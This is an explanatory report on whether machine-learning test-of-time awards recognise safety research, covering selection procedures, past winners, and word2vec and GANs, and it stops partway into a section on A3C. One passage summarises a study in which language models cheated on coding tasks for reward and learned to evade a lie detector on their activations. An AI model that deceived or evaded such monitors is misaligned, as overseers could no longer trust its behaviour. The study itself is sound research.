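# Do machine learning's test-of-time awards recognise safety and alignment research?

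## What are the test-of-time awards, and what counts as safety research?

A test-of-time award is a prize a research conference gives to a paper it published about ten years earlier, for the influence the paper has had since. The three leading conferences in machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, all give such an award. Past winners include papers on finding objects in photographs, generating images and controlling robots. Whether they also include research on making AI safe depends on what counts as "safety research", which people define differently. Much of that research is also still too recent to be eligible.

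### The three conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is the oldest of the three. It began as a workshop in 1980 and now usually meets in July. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018) dates from 1987 and meets in December. Its fortieth meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) started in 2013 and meets in spring.

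Researchers in most sciences publish their main results in journals, but machine learning researchers mostly publish theirs in conference proceedings, as full-length, peer-reviewed papers. Authors submit by a fixed date, reviewers assess all the submissions over the following months, and the conference publishes the papers it accepts, each of which is presented as a talk or a poster. According to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), that year's conference received 3,240 submissions, each of which had at least three reviews, and accepted 679, about one in five.

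The usual explanation for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. A conference calendar guarantees a decision within months, while a journal may take a year or more, and methods in this field age quickly. Some journals are well regarded, however. NeurIPS (2026) names three that take papers all year, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and has invited 88 of their papers to its December meeting to bring them more attention.

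Each conference now chooses its test-of-time winners from its own old papers, so work that appeared only in a journal, on a preprint server or on a company's website cannot win, however widely it was later used. Much early writing on AI safety appeared in such places.

### How the awards began

Machine learning was late to adopt test-of-time awards. In the blog post *The Machine Learning Award goes to …*, a researcher noted that theoretical computer science had the Gödel Prize while machine learning had nothing similar. The researcher suggested several reasons: people drifted in and out of the main conferences, almost every paper was soon forgotten, and the field's statistical, empirical and theoretical camps disagreed about what was important. One reader replied that computer vision had just begun to honour papers from 1997. A later commenter welcomed a new ten-year award at ICML, which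 was also open to papers from related conferences.

That description fits the 2008 ICML award, the earliest in the surviving records. The recording of the ceremony, *Award Paper Joint Session* (2008), lists it as "10 Year Best Paper". According to the blog post *co training 10 years later* (2008), it went to Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell for a 1998 paper on learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples, which had appeared at a different conference, COLT. The rule was tighter a year later, when ICML (2009) defined the "best 10-year paper" as the ICML 1999 paper that the committee judged to have had "the most significant and lasting impact". The winner received a certificate and a cheque for $800 and gave a retrospective talk, and each honourable mention received $200. The old name was still in use when Pereira (2010) reported the next award in *Googlers receive multiple awards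 at the 2010 International Conference on Machine Learning*, but the present name, Test of Time Award, had replaced it by the ICML (2017) awards.

NeurIPS apparently followed in 2017. It lists a test-of-time award that year to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper, and no earlier one has been found. ICLR's start date of 2024 is more certain, because ICLR (2024) called that year's award "inaugural" and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners* (2024) also reported it as new. ICLR could hardly have started much sooner, since it had no ten-year-old papers before 2023.

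The conferences describe the award's purpose slightly differently. ICML (2020) asked for substantial impact on machine learning, "including both research and practice". In its *Test of Time Award* (2018), NeurIPS mentioned only impact on the research community, and NeurIPS (2025) described papers that have shaped the research field. ICLR (2026) referred to lasting impact on the field. Under all four definitions, a paper must have changed machine learning itself. Its effect on the wider world can count under ICML's word "practice", but none of the four definitions requires that effect to be good.

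### Cohorts and the ten-year wait

Each conference considers the papers it accepted in a given year for the award once, about ten years later. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) state in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that ICML considered every paper from its 2016 conference and chose one winner, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. ICLR also considered its 2016 papers in 2026 and honoured two.

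The conferences have occasionally made exceptions to this rule. ICLR's first award covered papers from both 2013 and 2014 so that the earliest ones would not miss out. NeurIPS has been less strict about the interval. According to Google Research's *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* (2018), that year's award went to a 2007 paper by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, even though the previous year's winner was also from 2007. A paper normally has only one chance, so one that researchers come to appreciate only after fifteen years will usually have missed it.

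The rule also means that the awards lag far behind the field. The 2026 awards reflect what researchers were submitting in 2015 and 2016, about seven years before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. A research area that was tiny then has few eligible papers now, however large it is today.

### Best-paper awards

The same conferences also give new papers best-paper or outstanding-paper awards, which are easy to confuse with test-of-time awards in a list of honours. In 2025, NeurIPS named seven new papers as best papers or runners-up and gave its test-of-time award to one paper from 2015 (NeurIPS, 2025).

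Awards for new papers and test-of-time awards rest on different evidence. Judges of a new paper have the paper itself, the reviews and the opinions of specialists, and they have to guess at its future. In 2026 the ICML program chairs, who ran the selection of papers, included this guess in their criteria as "longevity potential". In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) wrote that their committee of twelve spent five weeks on 36 candidates. They conceded that the process was subjective and could overlook excellent work, since some of the best research is controversial among experts. They looked forward to 2036, when the same papers will come up for the test-of-time award. Judges will then have ten years of citations and follow-up work to go on.

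### Why anyone would consult these awards about safety

Most machine learning methods produce visible evidence of their value. When NeurIPS honoured Faster R-CNN, a method for detecting objects in images, the paper had more than 56,700 citations, and anyone could run the detector and see how well it worked. Safety research is harder to judge because success often means that something doesn't happen. Suppose a research group finds a way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users, developers adopt it, and no serious deception follows. An observer cannot tell whether the method prevented serious deception or whether none would have happened anyway.

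Funders, employers and donors still have to decide which groups to support, so they look for signs they can observe later: whether other researchers built on the work, whether companies adopted it, and whether experts still rate it highly after some years. A test-of-time award combines several of these signs in one line of a CV, which helps outsiders such as donors with no training in machine learning. *The Machine Learning Award goes to …* says that one function of a prize is to tell other people what the field considers good work, and that a short list of important papers would help outsiders find their way into the field.

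The awards can help such a donor only if the judges consider safety papers and value what makes them good. To check either condition, we first have to decide which papers count as safety papers.

### Alignment research, wider safety research and enabling methods

*Alignment research* is work whose stated aim is that AI systems pursue what people intend. A recent example is *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Mohammad Taufeeque, Stefan Heimersheim, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, which received an honourable mention among ICML's outstanding papers of 2026. It examines a training method that attaches a lie detector to a language model's internal activations and penalises the model whenever the detector fires. The model could learn to evade the detector and go on lying. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the researchers tried the method on coding tasks where a model could earn its reward by cheating.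 Some models deceived blatantly, while others evaded the detector through changes in their activations or behaviour. Heavy penalties, combined with a strong constraint on how far training could move the model from its starting point, reduced the problem. The honourable mention was for papers of that year, and the paper will be eligible for the test-of-time award in 2036.

*Wider safety research* deals with other failures and harms of machine learning, such as attacks, unfairness, privacy loss and unreliable predictions. In 2022 ICML gave its test-of-time award to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov. Poisoning means slipping harmful examples into the data a system learns from. The attack targets support vector machines, which sort items into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side.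 It uses gradient ascent, as AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) explains. The attacker takes a data point, finds the small change that would most increase the trained classifier's errors, makes that change, and repeats. This research is about harm, but it has little to do with the central worry of alignment research, that a system might competently pursue the wrong goal with no attacker involved.

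An *enabling method* is a general technique that alignment research later used, although nobody proposed it for safety. One example is the 2026 ICML winner, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. The method makes learning steadier by running many copies of a learning program in parallel, each in its own copy of the task, and letting all of them update one shared neural network. Agarwal and colleagues credit the paper with a major part in the success of reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training includes one of the main alignment techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model earns reward for answers that people prefer. But developers use reinforcement learning just as readily to make models better at mathematics or programming,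 and the award statement does not mention safety.

This report defines alignment research by a paper's stated aim because readers can check the aim in the paper itself. It is much harder to establish whether the work made any system safer, and a classification based on that would assume the answers to many of the questions that follow. Relying on the stated aim does make some papers awkward to classify. In 2009 ICML gave an honourable mention to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning program extra rewards along the way to speed up its learning. The paper sets out which extra rewards can be added without changing what the best behaviour is. Badly chosen ones teach the program to collect bonuses and neglect the task, which alignment researchers now treat as a core problem. But the paper's purpose was faster learning,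 so under this definition it is an enabling method at most.

Some newer papers are also hard to classify. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, one of ICLR's outstanding papers of 2026, measures how language models become less capable and less reliable when a user spreads instructions over several messages. Some readers will class this as a study of unreliable predictions, and so as wider safety research, while others will see it as ordinary product quality work. ICML's outstanding position paper of the same year, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, is entirely about alignment, but they warn that authorities could use alignment techniques for censorship. Because they aim to prevent a misuse of AI, the paper belongs with wider safety research, though it fits awkwardly.

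Whether the awards recognise safety research depends heavily on where these boundaries are drawn. If enabling methods count, the 2026 ICML award alone is enough to show that the awards recognise it. Under a definition that includes wider safety research, the poisoning paper also qualifies, as does *Learning Fair Representations*, a fairness paper by Rich Zemel and colleagues that won the following year (ICML, *Test-of-Time Award*, 2023). For alignment research in the strict sense, a lack of winners is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the judges passed such papers over or that hardly any were old enough to be considered.

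## How do the committees choose a winner?

None of the three conferences appears to have standing rules for its test-of-time award. Each year's organisers choose the method, and the announcement of the winner may describe it in several paragraphs, in half a sentence, or not at all. By contrast, FOCS, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has permanent rules. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *FOCS Test of Time Award Rules*, the conference's steering committee appoints six people, normally for two years, to select the winners. DSN, a conference on dependable computer systems, requires its award committee to publish its criteria before it starts.

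According to the machine learning announcements, the program chairs usually help choose the winner. Others who often take part are the general chair, who is responsible for the whole conference, and the senior area chairs, experienced researchers who work under the program chairs and each oversee the reviewing in one part of the field. All of them also have to handle the current year's thousands of submissions, so choosing among ten-year-old papers is a side task.

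### NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS set up a special committee, which shortlisted 18 papers from the 2009 conference. The committee based the shortlist partly on citations, according to VentureBeat (2019), and the winner had a little over 600. According to the conference's own wording, reproduced in KDnuggets' *NeurIPS 2019 Outstanding Paper Awards* (2019), NeurIPS created the committee "as in previous years" to find a paper with a significant and lasting impact on "our community". Neither account names the members or explains how they chose the winner from the shortlist.

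The 2020 method is much clearer, because the program chairs described it in NeurIPS (2020). They first widened the pool to papers from 2009, 2010 and 2011, and took the 12 with the most citations since publication. They then counted how often papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had cited each of the 12 over the previous two years, which gives some idea of whether machine learning researchers still use it. Finally, they asked all 64 senior area chairs to vote for up to three of the 12. The program chairs wrote that the vote was to "help" them pick a paper that the whole group was enthusiastic about, so they may have made the final choice themselves. They did not publish the vote totals or the other 11 titles.

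The 2020 winner came from the 2011 conference, a year early, so the next committee could choose from the 2010 or 2011 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, named its four members as Joelle Pineau, Max Welling, Ulrike von Luxburg and Léon Bottou, a winner in 2018. They chose 2010 because no paper from that conference had won. They ranked its papers by citations and set a cutoff of roughly 500, which left 16. Over two weeks, at least one member read each paper, and then the four met. Only one paper had the support of all four, and each had ranked it first.

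No other announcement from the three conferences describes the selection so fully. The selection also meant that papers from 2011 never had a year to themselves, because the following year's award went to a 2012 paper. Papers from 2009 and 2010 were considered twice, but those from 2011 were considered only in 2020, when they had to be among the 12 most-cited papers from the 2009, 2010 and 2011 conferences.

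Since then NeurIPS has published less about how it chooses. Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, reported only that the program chairs chose the winner unanimously. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, wrote that they followed "the usual practice", without describing it. They also mentioned that the winner had over 40,000 citations. In 2024 NeurIPS made an exception and honoured two papers. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, justified this by both papers' "undeniable influence" and gave their citation counts as more than 85,000 and more than 27,000.

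The 2025 post gives the criterion, the winner, its citation count and a few sentences on its influence. NeurIPS did not disclose who made the selection, how many papers they compared, or whether anyone voted. It disclosed more about that year's prizes for new papers, explaining that the program chairs and the datasets track chairs nominated the best-paper committee and that other senior organisers approved the nominations. Perhaps the organisers felt that such a widely cited paper needed no defence, but readers cannot tell from the post whether the selectors looked at anything besides the most famous papers of 2015.

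### ICML

Early on, ICML had an existing committee choose the winner. In 2010, its Best Paper Committee chose the ten-year award along with the prizes for new papers (ICML, 2010).

By 2020, ICML had a separate committee of eleven to advise on the award. The general chair, David Blei, and the two program chairs, Aarti Singh and Hal Daumé III, consulted it and made the decision. Three of the eleven had run ICML 2010, one as general chair and two as program chairs, so they had known the candidates as new submissions. Committee members nominated papers and wrote supporting comments, four of which ICML published. One nominator noted that recent papers still quoted the winner's theorems and borrowed its proof technique. Another called it a "nice, original analysis" that had influenced both theory and practice. The announcement doesn't mention any citation threshold.

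ICML's 2023 program chairs handled the award themselves. They considered every paper from ICML 2013, picked out three that were, in their words, "well cited and well followed up", and discussed these before choosing a winner. Unusually, ICML published reasons for the two runners-up as well as the winner. In 2025, the ICML awards page listed a winner and two honourable mentions with only their abstracts.

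Kilian Weinberger, a program co-chair of ICML 2016, organised the selection for ICML's 2026 award. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the 2026 program and position-paper chairs, the process narrowed the 2016 papers to a shortlist of eight based on "citations and scholarly reputation". Leading researchers in each paper's sub-field then gave their opinion of its long-term impact and suitability for the award, and one paper "emerged as a clear winner". The announcement leaves out the other seven titles, the names of the researchers, and who made the final decision.

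ICML used a more elaborate procedure for new papers that year. The program chairs drew 53 candidates from all eight of the conference's subject areas, because reviewers in different areas apply different standards. They then cut the list to 22, with topic diversity as one of the criteria. A committee of eleven read anonymised copies, with two readers for each paper, and members with a conflict of interest recused themselves. Agarwal and colleagues describe no similar steps to help small areas in the test-of-time selection. A paper from a small area can therefore get help in its first year that it will not get ten years later, when it competes directly with papers on the most popular methods from its year.

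### ICLR

ICLR's procedure is the simplest, or at least the most briefly described. For the first award, in 2024, the program chairs reviewed the eligible papers and "looked for ones with long-lasting impact", according to ICLR. The general chair joined them in 2025 (ICLR, 2025). In 2026, ICLR says, the program chairs again chose alone. They named two winners, whereas the two previous years each had a winner and a runner-up.

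None of the three announcements mentions citations, a shortlist, a vote or outside advice. The early ICLR conferences were small, so a few chairs could plausibly have gone through every title. They may well have checked citation counts too, since these take seconds to look up.

### Where citations count and where judgement enters

In 2020 and 2021, the two years for which NeurIPS published a full method, judges chose the winners from papers above a citation cutoff. Neither year's account includes any way for a judge to add a paper below it. ICML's 2026 shortlist was a little more flexible, since "scholarly reputation" could in principle help a paper with fewer citations, and in 2020 ICML's committee members could apparently nominate whatever papers they liked.

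The Runtime Verification conference (RV), a smaller meeting about checking programs while they run, automatically shortlists every paper with at least 50 citations, and its selectors can add others if they give a written reason. RV also lets unsuccessful papers from earlier years return, so a paper that becomes influential late can still win.

*Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) ranked 40 test-of-time winners from various computing conferences against the most-cited papers of their years, using citation counts from ten years after publication. In 25 cases the winner came first both on citations and on the study's own measure, which tracks how a paper's influence spreads through the papers that cite it. The study also scored each winner's place in the citation ranking, giving 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the average was 0.77. Since those 25 winners scored 1, the other 15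 must average about 0.39, which corresponds to a place between second and third. So the judges sometimes passed over the most-cited paper, but they seldom went far down the list.

*CausalCite* (2023) compares 72 winners from ten AI conferences, including these three, with ten randomly chosen papers from the same conference and year as each winner. Three example winners scored ten to a hundred times as high as the papers they were compared with on the study's own citation-based estimate of impact. This confirms that winners come from the extreme top of the range, but it doesn't show how committees choose between the few papers there, because most papers picked at random were never in contention.

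The 2019 award is the clearest evidence that NeurIPS committees use judgement as well as citation counts. The 2010 cohort had 16 papers with 500 or more citations by 2021, so a 2009 paper with a little over 600 in 2019 was probably not near the top of its list of 18. The committee must have valued something about it besides its citations. Committees can, for example, value a paper for being early. AIhub reported that ICML's 2022 committee noted that the winner was among the earliest papers on its theme, as well as among the most influential. The recent NeurIPS winners are less informative because a committee using its judgement might well choose the same paper as a sort by citation count when that paper has 27,000 or 85,000 citations.

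### Whether benefit to society or avoided harm counts

The three conferences' published criteria for this award all require influence on the field, and none mentions safety or alignment. The loosest term is "suitability", on which experts consulted by ICML gave their views in 2026. They could have taken it to include a paper's social value, but nothing in the announcement suggests that any of them did.

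The nominators' comments from 2020 show that ICML's committee took "practice" in that year's criterion to mean that people use the method. The nominators praised the winning method as a tool for designing experiments and for tuning the settings of other learning systems. A widely used safety technique would qualify on the same terms, but it would get no extra credit for preventing accidents.

NeurIPS came closest to a social criterion in its prizes for new papers. The 2019 judges used nine criteria, including insight, rigour, elegance and reproducibility, but none concerned effects on society. In 2020 NeurIPS added the question "Does it accurately describe the broader impact of the research?" A paper with harmful uses could still meet this criterion by describing them accurately. The question did not apply to the test-of-time award, for which NeurIPS described only the citation counts and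 the vote.

Some award statements mention harm. In 2023 the ICML program chairs wrote that the winner's subject had become more important because AI systems were affecting society in "potentially biased and unfair ways". The 2024 ICLR statement on that year's runner-up begins with the need to understand when neural networks might behave in undesirable ways. Both statements then credit the paper with helping to start a research area. Judges may care about harm and seem free to let it influence them, but the criteria don't require them to consider it.

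The more formal awards, from FOCS and DSN, have broader criteria, but neither specifically mentions harm avoided. FOCS counts impact on other disciplines and on practice. DSN asks for an assessment in several areas and gives academic, educational, technical and industrial impact as examples. Its list is open-ended, though, and the conference is about dependable systems.

### A safety paper with 800 citations

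Suppose specialists think highly of an alignment paper that has 800 citations after ten years, which is a lot by ordinary standards. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counted 2,375,612 citations to the 18,701 papers that NeurIPS published from 2014 to 2024, or about 127 each. That average includes recent papers that have had little time to collect citations, so the alignment paper's lead over papers of its own age would be smaller than these figures suggest.

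Under the 2020 NeurIPS procedure the paper first has to be one of the 12 most cited from three conferences. The program chairs did not publish the count of the twelfth paper, but the 2021 figures allow a rough estimate. If the cohorts of 2009 and 2011 resembled that of 2010, which had 16 papers with about 500 citations or more, the three together had about 48. Citation counts are very uneven, and as a rule of thumb, doubling the threshold leaves about a quarter as many papers above it. On that rule 12 of the 48 papers had at least 1,000 citations, and about 19 had at least 800:

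48 × (500/800)² ≈ 19

The safety paper would then rank about nineteenth for 12 places and be eliminated at the first step, before any of the 64 voters saw its title. This is a crude estimate. The 2021 counts are from a year later, so the threshold in 2020 may have been somewhat lower, and the paper might just have qualified.

If it had, the count of recent citations could have helped or hurt it. A paper in a growing field gets many of its citations late, which would have helped. But the chairs counted only citations at the three conferences, so those in policy reports, security research or unpublished technical work would have been left out. Winning the vote would have been harder. The 64 chairs had up to three votes each, for a total of at most 192, or an average of 16 for each of the 12 papers. If five of the chairs worked on safety and all voted for the paper, it would still have needed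 many votes from chairs in other areas.

The same paper would have fared better at the start under the 2021 method. Its 800 citations exceed the threshold of 500, so at least one of the four committee members would have had to read it and judge it on its content. It would probably have lost at the meeting, where everyone supported the winner.

At ICML in 2026 the paper would most likely fail to make the shortlist. Citation counts have grown with the field, and the eighth most-cited paper of ICML 2016 probably has several thousand. Only "scholarly reputation" could make up for having fewer, and whoever drew up the list would have to know of that reputation. The next step would suit a safety paper well, because specialists in its sub-field would assess it and know what it had contributed. However, the specialists gave opinions only on the eight papers already chosen, and the announcement gives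 no sign that they could propose others.

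## What kinds of work have won?

Most of the winners are papers that other researchers use in their own work, and a selection that starts from citation counts favours such papers. From 2017 to 2026 the three conferences honoured 24 papers, ten each at NeurIPS and ICML and four at ICLR. The count leaves out the 2026 NeurIPS award, which should go to a paper from 2016. No announcement of it had been found by 7 December 2026, when a Chinese news report, 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026), listed the conference's best new papers.

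The table gives each winner a rough label for its main contribution. A dash means that no runner-up has come to light.

| Year | Conference | Winner | Main contribution | Runners-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Rahimi and Recht, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* | Training method | – |
| 2017 | ICML | Gelly and Silver, *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* | Reinforcement learning | *Pegasos*; *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* |
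| 2018 | NeurIPS | Bottou and Bousquet, *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* | Theory | – |
| 2018 | ICML | Collobert and Weston, *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* | Architecture | – |
| 2019 | NeurIPS | Xiao, *Dual Averaging Method for Regularized Stochastic Learning and Online Optimization* | Training method | – |
| 2019 | ICML | Mairal and colleagues, *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* | Training method | – |
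| 2020 | NeurIPS | Recht and colleagues, *Hogwild!* | Training method | – |
| 2020 | ICML | Srinivas and colleagues, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* | Theory | – |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Hoffman, Blei and Bach, *Online Learning for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* | Training method | – |
| 2021 | ICML | Welling and Teh, *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* | Training method | – |
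| 2022 | NeurIPS | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (AlexNet) | Architecture | – |
| 2022 | ICML | Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* | Attack | *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*; *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Mikolov and colleagues, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (word2vec) | Representation | – |
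| 2023 | ICML | Zemel and colleagues, *Learning Fair Representations* | Fairness | Two papers |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Goodfellow and colleagues, *Generative Adversarial Nets* (GANs) | Generative model | – |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* | Architecture | – |
| 2024 | ICML | Donahue and colleagues, *DeCAF* | Representation | – |
| 2024 | ICLR | Kingma and Welling, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (variational autoencoders) | Generative model | *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* |
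| 2025 | NeurIPS | Ren and colleagues, *Faster R-CNN* | Architecture | – |
| 2025 | ICML | Ioffe and Szegedy, *Batch Normalization* | Training method | *Trust Region Policy Optimization*; *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* |
| 2025 | ICLR | Kingma and Ba, *Adam* | Training method | *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* |
| 2026 | ICML | Mnih and colleagues, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (A3C) | Reinforcement learning | – |
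| 2026 | ICLR | Radford, Metz and Chintala, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (DCGAN) | Generative model | – |
| 2026 | ICLR | Lillicrap and colleagues, *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (DDPG) | Reinforcement learning | – |

### From large-scale optimisation to deep learning

Eight of the 24 winning papers present training methods, which are faster or steadier ways to fit a model to data. Four present architectures or complete systems. Three present generative models, which produce new images or other data, and three concern reinforcement learning. Two present representations, which turn words or images into numbers that other programs can use, two are mainly theory, and two deal with attacks and unfairness. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, *Hogwild!* contains a convergence proof, and the 2020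 ICML winner presents a practical tool as well as theory.

The winners up to 2021 date from 2007 to 2011, when datasets were becoming too large for the standard algorithms. Kernel machines, then among the leading methods, compared every training example with every other, so a million examples required about half a trillion comparisons. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a modest number of randomly chosen features could replace those comparisons, allowing a simple linear model to do nearly as well as a kernel machine.

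Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet explained why imprecise optimisation methods do well on large datasets. They split a model's error into three parts, which come from the limits of the type of model, the limits of the data, and stopping the optimisation before it reaches the best fit. A computer has time to optimise precisely when there is little data, but when data is plentiful and time is limited, using more examples reduces error more than fitting a few precisely. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example or small batch, is imprecise but gets through examples quickly, so it often has the lowest error on new data.

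Several other winners extended this approach to particular problems. Matthew Hoffman, David Blei and Francis Bach used it to sort very large text collections into topics, and AIhub's *Congratulations to the NeurIPS 2021 award winners!* (2021) describes their paper as the first stepping stone to similar procedures for a much broader class of models. Lin Xiao's method sets many of a model's weights to zero as it learns. Such models can take less computing power to run and are often easier to understand, according to AIhub's *NeurIPS outstanding paper awards* (2020). Xiao called the method "a simple extension" of a paper by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft Research's Lin Xiao earns Test of Time award at NeurIPS*.

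Two of the first ten winners pointed towards later AI systems. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver improved a search algorithm for the game of Go by adding knowledge learned before and during play. *Seminal Ideas from 2007* (Ukhanova, 2017) notes that Silver went on to lead research on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained neural networks on several language tasks at once, using one shared table of word vectors. *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* credits their paper with leading the way on pretraining word vectors and applying convolutional networks to text, practices that spread only much later. Most language researchers used shallower models in 2008, and Facebook (2018) said that the paper's ideas took several years to become mainstream, so an award with a five-year wait would probably have missed it.

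Theirs was the only deep-learning paper among the first ten winners. Since 2022, when the 2012 papers became eligible, neural networks have been central to 12 of the 14 winners, and the other two are the papers on attacks and unfairness. The change began with AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. DeCAF followed directly from that result. According to its abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024), its researchers took the internal activations of a network trained to recognise objects and reused them for other visual tasks, where they beat the existing methods.

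Later winners also used methods from other winning papers. Both of ICLR's 2026 winners, DCGAN and DDPG, used Adam and batch normalisation, which won test-of-time awards in 2025. A method that becomes standard can collect citations from every area that uses it, which helps explain why training methods are the largest group of winners.

No paper that is mainly theory has won since 2020, although the conferences still honour new theory. 网易 reported that one of the NeurIPS best papers of 2026 answers a question from a 1999 textbook about the exact scale at which learning is possible. One of ICML's two outstanding papers that year settled what Agarwal and colleagues call a "long-standing" question about how many steps a program needs to sample accurately from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Specialists can recognise such results at once, but far fewer researchers will need to cite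 them than will cite an optimiser.

Rahimi criticised the field's priorities in the 2017 award talk, comparing machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on techniques, such as batch normalisation, without knowing why they worked. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, objected that engineers have often built useful things before anyone could explain them.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer of a network during training, won at ICML in 2025. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy reported that it reached the same accuracy on an image task with 14 times fewer training steps, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025). They thought it worked by stopping each layer's inputs from shifting as the earlier layers learned. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*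 (2018) by making the inputs shift again, and the method still helped. Adam also won an award in 2025, although Reddi, Kale and Kumar had found an error in its convergence proof in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018) and constructed a simple problem on which it settles on the worst possible answer. People kept using both methods despite these findings. An award is therefore good evidence that a method became standard, but weaker evidence that its inventors understood why it worked.

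### Word2vec

The 2023 NeurIPS winner, by Tomas Mikolov and four colleagues at Google, is one of two 2013 papers behind word2vec. This program turns each word into a vector, a list of up to about a thousand numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors.

Training starts from random vectors. The program moves through a text one word at a time and tries to predict the words within a few places on either side, adjusting the vectors so that the true neighbours become more probable. Calculating a probability for every word in a large vocabulary would be slow, so the paper introduced a shortcut, *negative sampling*. The program takes a real pair of neighbours, such as "strong" and "coffee", together with a few random words, and learns only to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. For a word *w*, a true neighbour *c* and random words *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, it maximises

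log σ(v_w · u_c) + Σᵢ log σ(−v_w · u_nᵢ)

Here v and u are the vectors of the words, v · u is large when the two vectors point the same way, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The first term moves the vectors of real neighbours closer together, and the other terms move the vectors of random words away. With a large text, two to five random words per pair are enough. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which made training two to ten times faster.

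Some relations between words turned out to correspond to directions in the vector space. If we take the vector for Madrid, subtract the one for Spain and add the one for France, the result is closest to the vector for Paris.

Many earlier language programs treated words as unrelated symbols, so what they learned about "hotel" didn't help with "motel". Word vectors existed but took a long time to train. Mikolov and colleagues listed a training time of two months for Collobert and Weston's vectors and one day for their own, even though theirs had 20 times as many numbers per word and were trained on far more text.

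Google released the code and a set of ready-made vectors. For about five years, many language systems started from these vectors or from a rival set, Stanford's GloVe. Researchers also applied the method to other sequences, such as the products a shopper views or the steps of a random walk through a social network. Models that give a word a different vector in each sentence displaced the method from about 2018, well before the award.

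### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into, say, an image. The discriminator looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real training data. Training alternates between them: the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator then changes in whatever way makes the discriminator more likely to be wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as a game over a single quantity, which the discriminator D tries to make large and the generator G tries to make small:

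E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over random inputs z. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator assigns each image the probability p_data/(p_data + p_G) of being real, where p_data is how often the image occurs in the real data and p_G is how often the generator produces it. The game has one solution, in which the two frequencies are equal for every image and the discriminator assigns every image a probability of 1/2.

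Many earlier generative models had to make a long series of small random changes, called a Markov chain, to produce a sample. A GAN doesn't need a Markov chain for training or for generating samples, according to the abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #NeurIPS2024 award winners* (2024). The discriminator also learns from examples what makes an image realistic, so no one has to write it down.

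The theory assumes ideal networks, and real GANs were hard to train. One network could overpower the other, or the generator could end up producing only a few images that the other network reliably classified as real. DCGAN made training much more dependable by arranging convolutional layers in a particular way. In their award statement, ICLR's chairs said that it "kickstarted the subfield of image generation". Other groups then used GANs to sharpen photographs, invent faces and make deepfakes. The chairs acknowledged that diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, but honoured DCGAN as a key step in establishing the field.

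### A3C and the training of language models

Reinforcement learning with neural networks used to be unstable, partly because a program playing a game sees long runs of nearly identical situations. If it learns from them in order, its network adapts to the current situation and gets worse at the others. DeepMind's earlier solution was to store past experience and replay it in random order, but this took a lot of memory and ruled out algorithms that have to learn from their current behaviour.

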